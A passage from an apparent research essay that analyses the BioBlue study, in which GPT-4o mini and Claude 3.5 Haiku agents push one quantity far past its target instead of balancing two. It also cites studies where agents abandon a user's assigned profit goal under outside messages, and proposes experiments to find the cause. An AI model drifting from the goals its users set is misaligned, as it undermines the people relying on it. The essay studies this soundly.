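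They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every such pair correctly gives 1. For example, if the program gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

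| Test questions | Average change in AUROC | p-value | Models with better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a benchmark left out of training | +0.019 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |
| From the same benchmarks as the training questions | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |

On unseen benchmarks, the bands helped the program rank about 19 more pairs correctly in every thousand. The gain is small but useful because developers most need predictions for tasks they haven't tested. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bands had no effect. It may overstate how certain the result is, because all 12 models answered questions from the same six benchmarks.

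The gain also doesn't prove that the models' propensities caused their failures. The program received each question's bands, not the model's measured propensities. A band may be narrow partly because the question's options are hard to tell apart, which could cause errors even in a model with no bias. Replacing each band with its midpoint made predictions on unseen benchmarks slightly worse, so the width helped prediction, but it could reflect difficulty as well as propensity.

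### One score for preferences and tendencies

An agent's score for bias towards red is the same whether it wants red things or has learned to pick any option that contains the word "red". Giving up the red pot for an extra $100 isn't enough to show a preference, because the agent may not be weighing one outcome against another. A large difference in money could also outweigh a learned pull towards the word.

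The prompts make this harder to judge. One of them told models to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than double the expected value. A model that switches to the risky option when its expected value is about double may only be following that instruction.

In a devaluation test, researchers could tell the agent that someone will repaint both pots blue before it collects its choice, and see whether its bias towards red disappears.

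The sales agent's developers could likewise place it on a scale of haste. A report whose totals already match the ledger would have a wide band of haste within which an agent gets it right, while a report with one small discrepancy would have a narrow band. The developers could use the agent's score to predict which reports it will get wrong, but not to determine whether it hurries in order to finish early.

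## A worked case: agents that stop balancing two objectives

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) describes a systematic failure whose cause is still unknown. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, as agents in simulations where the best policy is to keep quantities in balance. The agents often started well, then pushed one quantity up step after step and neglected the other. Both models are outdated, and the paper's February 2026 revision doesn't add newer ones. But the simulations are simple enough that readers can work out the best action at any step, which makes the case useful for trying to separate inability, preference and learned tendency.

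### Four simulations and their results

Each model ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step the agent saw the current quantities, answered with one or two whole numbers, and then saw the resulting reward or penalty. The full record of a run fit easily in the model's context window.

| Simulation | The agent's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes, which regrow more slowly when fewer remain | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, often in a repeating cycle, and Claude harvested too much |
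| One level | Keep a bodily level near its target while random changes disturb it | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Do the same for two independent levels | Both models often pushed one level far above its target |
| Two totals | Divide up to ten units per step between two totals, each of which pays less per unit as it grows | Both models often gave everything to one total, though less often after a hint |

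In the simulations with levels, the agent can raise a level by consuming something but can't lower it. If a level is too high, the agent has to enter 0 and wait.

In one run with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for 41 steps. It then began adding to level B when B needed nothing, and by step 96 B was 232 above its target of 100. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that agents usually don't recover once they start to fail, although some runs succeeded to the end.

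The paper gives no overall failure rates. Its tables show what the failures look like in selected stretches of failed runs, and readers who want statistics have to calculate them from the published logs. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging would hide the pattern, because the failures start at different steps and may favour either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the quantities over runs, but they could still have counted the runs that failed.

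### Two steps worked through

In another run with two levels, GPT-4o mini had brought level A exactly to its target by step 98, while level B was 10,657 too high. The best answer was "0, 0", but the agent entered "0, 325". A random change added 2 more, leaving B 10,984 above its target.

The agent earned 1 for each unit it consumed and lost 10 for each unit by which B missed its target:

- Reward for consuming: 325
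- Penalty for the surplus: 10 × 10,984 = 109,840

Most of that penalty came from earlier steps. If the agent had entered "0, 0", the penalty would still have been 106,590. The action therefore earned 325 but added 3,250 to the penalty, a net loss of 2,925 on that step alone. A surplus also adds to the penalty on every step until it is gone. At step 31 of the same run, the agent had added 15 unneeded units to B. It earned 15 for them, but they added 150 to the penalty on each of the 70 steps from then to the end, or 10,500 in all.

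The other example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's attempt to divide units between two totals, without the hint. Before the last step, total A was 1,066 and total B was 154. The agent gave all ten units to A, as it had on every step shown since the eleventh. The reward for a harvest follows the natural logarithm of the total:

- Ten units to A: 100 × ln(1,076 / 1,066) ≈ 0.9
- Ten units to B: 100 × ln(164 / 154) ≈ 6.3

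Adding to the neglected total would have earned almost seven times as much. Over the whole run, which started with totals of 110 and 120, the agent earned about 253 by the same formula. It would have earned about 336 if it had finished with 615 in each total.

Some failures in the paper are less serious. In one run with the hint, Claude alternated between "5, 5" and "6, 4" and finished with totals of 659 and 571. The paper lists this as needlessly favouring one objective, but the run scored 335.0 out of a possible 335.5 by the same formula.

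### Which preferences the rewards rule out

An agent that wanted the highest total reward and could tell which action would earn it would not have made either of these choices. The agents also can't have been trying to end the run early, because every run lasted 100 steps. But they could have preferred something else.

For example, the record doesn't fit well with the idea that GPT-4o mini cared about the reward for consuming and ignored the penalty. The supply was unlimited, so an agent that wanted to consume as much as possible could have asked for a million units at once. Instead, from step 31, GPT-4o mini raised its requests for B by 5 at a time: 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and eventually 325. When level A ran short, it usually requested units only for A, although it could have requested them for both.

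The agent may instead have preferred doing something to doing nothing. After step 7 of this run, the paper's table includes 22 steps for which it also shows the step before. In all 22, the agent fed A if A had been below its target, and otherwise fed B. It never entered "0, 0", although this was often the right answer. The same pattern could come from a learned tendency to give at least one positive number, or from a failure to understand that a level can be too high. The pattern comes from one selected run, and it doesn't hold everywhere, since in the run that went well for 41 steps, the agent later fed B at a step where A was short.

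Claude's choices could instead reflect a preference for increasing whichever total is already larger. A preference for consuming can't explain why A got all ten units, because every way of dividing them consumes the same amount.

### The authors' hypotheses

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose four explanations, which may overlap:

- Self-imitation: as the record of the run grows, the agent increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. This resembles the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues found in bandit tasks.
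- Defaulting to maximisation: when the agent is uncertain, it reverts to an assumption that more is better, which is common in reinforcement learning.
- Difficulty with several objectives: training may have taught models to add up rewards in fixed proportions, so that plenty of one thing makes up for a lack of another.
- Internal drift: long, repetitive tasks may shift the model's activations towards more erratic behaviour, perhaps somewhat as boredom or stress affects people. The authors advise caution about this comparison.

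The paper leaves open whether the failures are mainly limits of capability, biases from training, or default tendencies. Self-imitation is a learned tendency. Defaulting to maximisation could be a preference for larger amounts or a habit of choosing them. Difficulty with several objectives could be an inability or a preference that training instilled.

The third hypothesis can't explain Claude's run on its own. An agent that adds the two totals together would be indifferent between "10, 0" and "5, 5", so something else would have to push it to the extreme.

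### How far the existing controls go

BioBlue contains three comparisons that bear on the cause. One is between runs with one level and runs with two. Both models succeeded with one level, so they can compare a number with a target and wait when the number is too high, but this doesn't show that they can do so for two levels at once over a long run. GPT-4o mini kept part of this skill even in the run where B finished almost 11,000 too high. After step 99, A was 6 below its target, and the agent added exactly 6.

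The competent starts are also evidence against inability, though the evidence is stronger in some runs than in others. Forty-one good steps would be hard to achieve by luck. In one run with two totals, however, GPT-4o mini divided the units evenly only once, continued with "4, 6", "3, 7", "2, 8" and "1, 9", and gave everything to B from the sixth step. An even split is an obvious first guess, so one good step is little evidence of skill.

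A late start is also hard to explain by a fixed preference for one quantity, because such a preference should affect the agent's choices from the beginning. Different runs favoured different quantities, so a general preference for A or for B can't explain them all.

Both versions of the prompt explained that each total would yield less reward as it grew. One added a hint that it was therefore beneficial to balance the totals. According to the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, Claude mostly succeeded with the hint and failed without it. So Claude could usually divide the units well when told that balancing was beneficial. Without the hint, it may have been unable to work this out from the description of the rewards, or it may have been able to but didn't. The hint could also have worked simply as an instruction. GPT-4o mini's run that began with a single even split included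 the hint, so being told the right policy isn't always enough.

Self-imitation explains several details that the other accounts don't. Claude's run without the hint started with A slightly behind, so giving A more was correct. The agent entered "6, 4", "7, 3" and "8, 2", which brought the totals almost level at 149 and 151. It then continued to "9, 1" and "10, 0", although giving A more was no longer correct.

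The regular steps of 5 in GPT-4o mini's run also look like a continued number sequence. In the run that had gone well for 41 steps, the requests for B fell near the end from 10 to 3, one unit at a time, while B was more than 200 too high. An agent trying to maximise B would have had no reason to ask for less. The right correction was to go straight to 0, though the falling numbers might have been a slow attempt at correction.

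Self-imitation alone doesn't explain why agents with one level rarely failed, since their records also filled up with their own actions. One plausible explanation is that having two levels makes a mistake more likely, and the agent then repeats the mistake by copying its earlier actions.

### Self-imitation in other long tasks

Experiments on other tasks show that a model's earlier outputs can cause later errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

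If all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the record. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record.

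*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested one of BioBlue's models, GPT-4o mini, in eight environments. The model's average score was 64.6 with the full record and 71.1 when the software periodically deleted all but the latest exchange. Deletion raised the score from 62 to 81 in a maze but lowered it from 62.0 to 54.5 in household chores, where the agent may have needed the deleted information. Deletion also shortens the record, so this comparison can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of the record's length.

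Goal drift can also pass from one model to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a stock-trading simulation to maximise profit while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o mini gradually abandoned the profit goal, while newer models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, generally moved even further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the study's trading experiments.

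In a variation, each model first pursued profit itself, and the researchers then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched. Copying their earlier actions is a good explanation, but the models may also have inferred from the record that the user wanted profit.

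Ordinary conversations show the same influence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote code for one method of plotting data and then had to use another. It carried over a setting from its first answer, which introduced a bug. Without that answer in its context, it wrote correct code. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stick to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good.

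These results make self-imitation a credible cause of BioBlue's failures, particularly for GPT-4o mini. They don't establish it, because BioBlue's agents always had their own record in view. They also give a reason to expect newer models, especially those that reason before acting, to do better.

### The missing tests

Pihlakas (2025) proposed many of the tests that could decide the matter in a June 2025 research plan, *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*. They include showing the agent only the latest state, shortening its record, returning it to a point before the failure, inserting runaway steps into a healthy record, relabeling the actions, and swapping the words "reward" and "penalty". The February 2026 paper does not report results for any of these tests.

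Most of the tests can start from a saved moment in a failed run and record only the agent's next action. Researchers could repeat each version 50 times, at several moments before and after the failure begins. They should include moments when a level is only about 20 too high because, as Pihlakas points out, an agent that sees only an extreme value could infer that someone has been pushing it up and keep raising it.

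Researchers can replace the agent's history with a balanced one of the same length while keeping the current state. The new history can end with a random jump that explains why B is now too high. This test is the reverse of inserting runaway steps, and researchers should do both. If runaway steps make a working agent fail and balanced steps make a failing one recover, the content of the history is a cause of the failure.

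Another test is to show the agent only the current state, giving it the usual system prompt and the latest quantities but no record. Comparing the results with those from the balanced record separates the effect of length from that of content, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. An agent that succeeds with no record but fails with any long one has trouble with length, but length is probably not the problem if the agent succeeds with a balanced record of equal length.

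The researchers could give the model the rules, the current state and the record in a fresh context, with the record presented as a table of someone else's actions, and ask it to recommend the next action. A correct answer would show that the model can work out what to do from the same information. The model might still copy the actions in the table, so the researchers should also ask the question without the record.

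**Relabeling the actions** replaces the numbers with randomly ordered codes, one of which means "hold both levels steady". The agent gets a new key to the codes at each step, so it can no longer continue a sequence such as 310, 315, 320 by writing the next number. The code for holding steady also lets it choose to do nothing without entering a zero. If that code alone stops the failure, the agent may have been avoiding zeros rather than pursuing a surplus.

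Researchers can **declare the surplus worthless**, which is a form of outcome devaluation. With two levels, they announce that consuming no longer earns anything, while the penalty for missing the target remains. With two totals, they announce that further units of the larger total earn nothing. An agent that acts for those rewards should then stop pursuing the surplus. To check that the agent has understood, they can ask a separate copy what each action would now earn. They should also use a neutral announcement of the same length as a control.

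As with the sales agent, each explanation predicts different results:

| Test | Can't balance two quantities | Prefers the reward for the surplus | Copies its own recent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced history, same state | Fails | Adds to the surplus | Chooses well |
| Current state only | Fails, unless long records were the difficulty | Adds to the surplus | Chooses well |
| Fresh context | Recommends a poor action | Can recommend a good action | Recommends a good action, at least without the record |
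| New labels at each step | Fails | Finds the code that adds to the surplus | Mostly stops adding to it |
| Surplus worthless | Fails | Stops adding to it | Continues |

The third column covers only one preference. An agent that wanted a large number for its own sake would keep adding to the surplus even after it became worthless, but it should still look for the code that raises the number. An agent that has learned to treat more as better, without copying its record, would also keep adding to the surplus after a balanced history. The devaluation test could distinguish this agent from one that wants the reward.

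Researchers should run the tests separately for each model and simulation. Claude's improvement after the hint suggests that it sometimes hadn't reached a conclusion it could have used, while GPT-4o mini's regular sequences are more suggestive of copying. Running the same tests on current models would show whether they still fail in this way. Before running any of these tests, researchers should count the failed runs in the original simulations.
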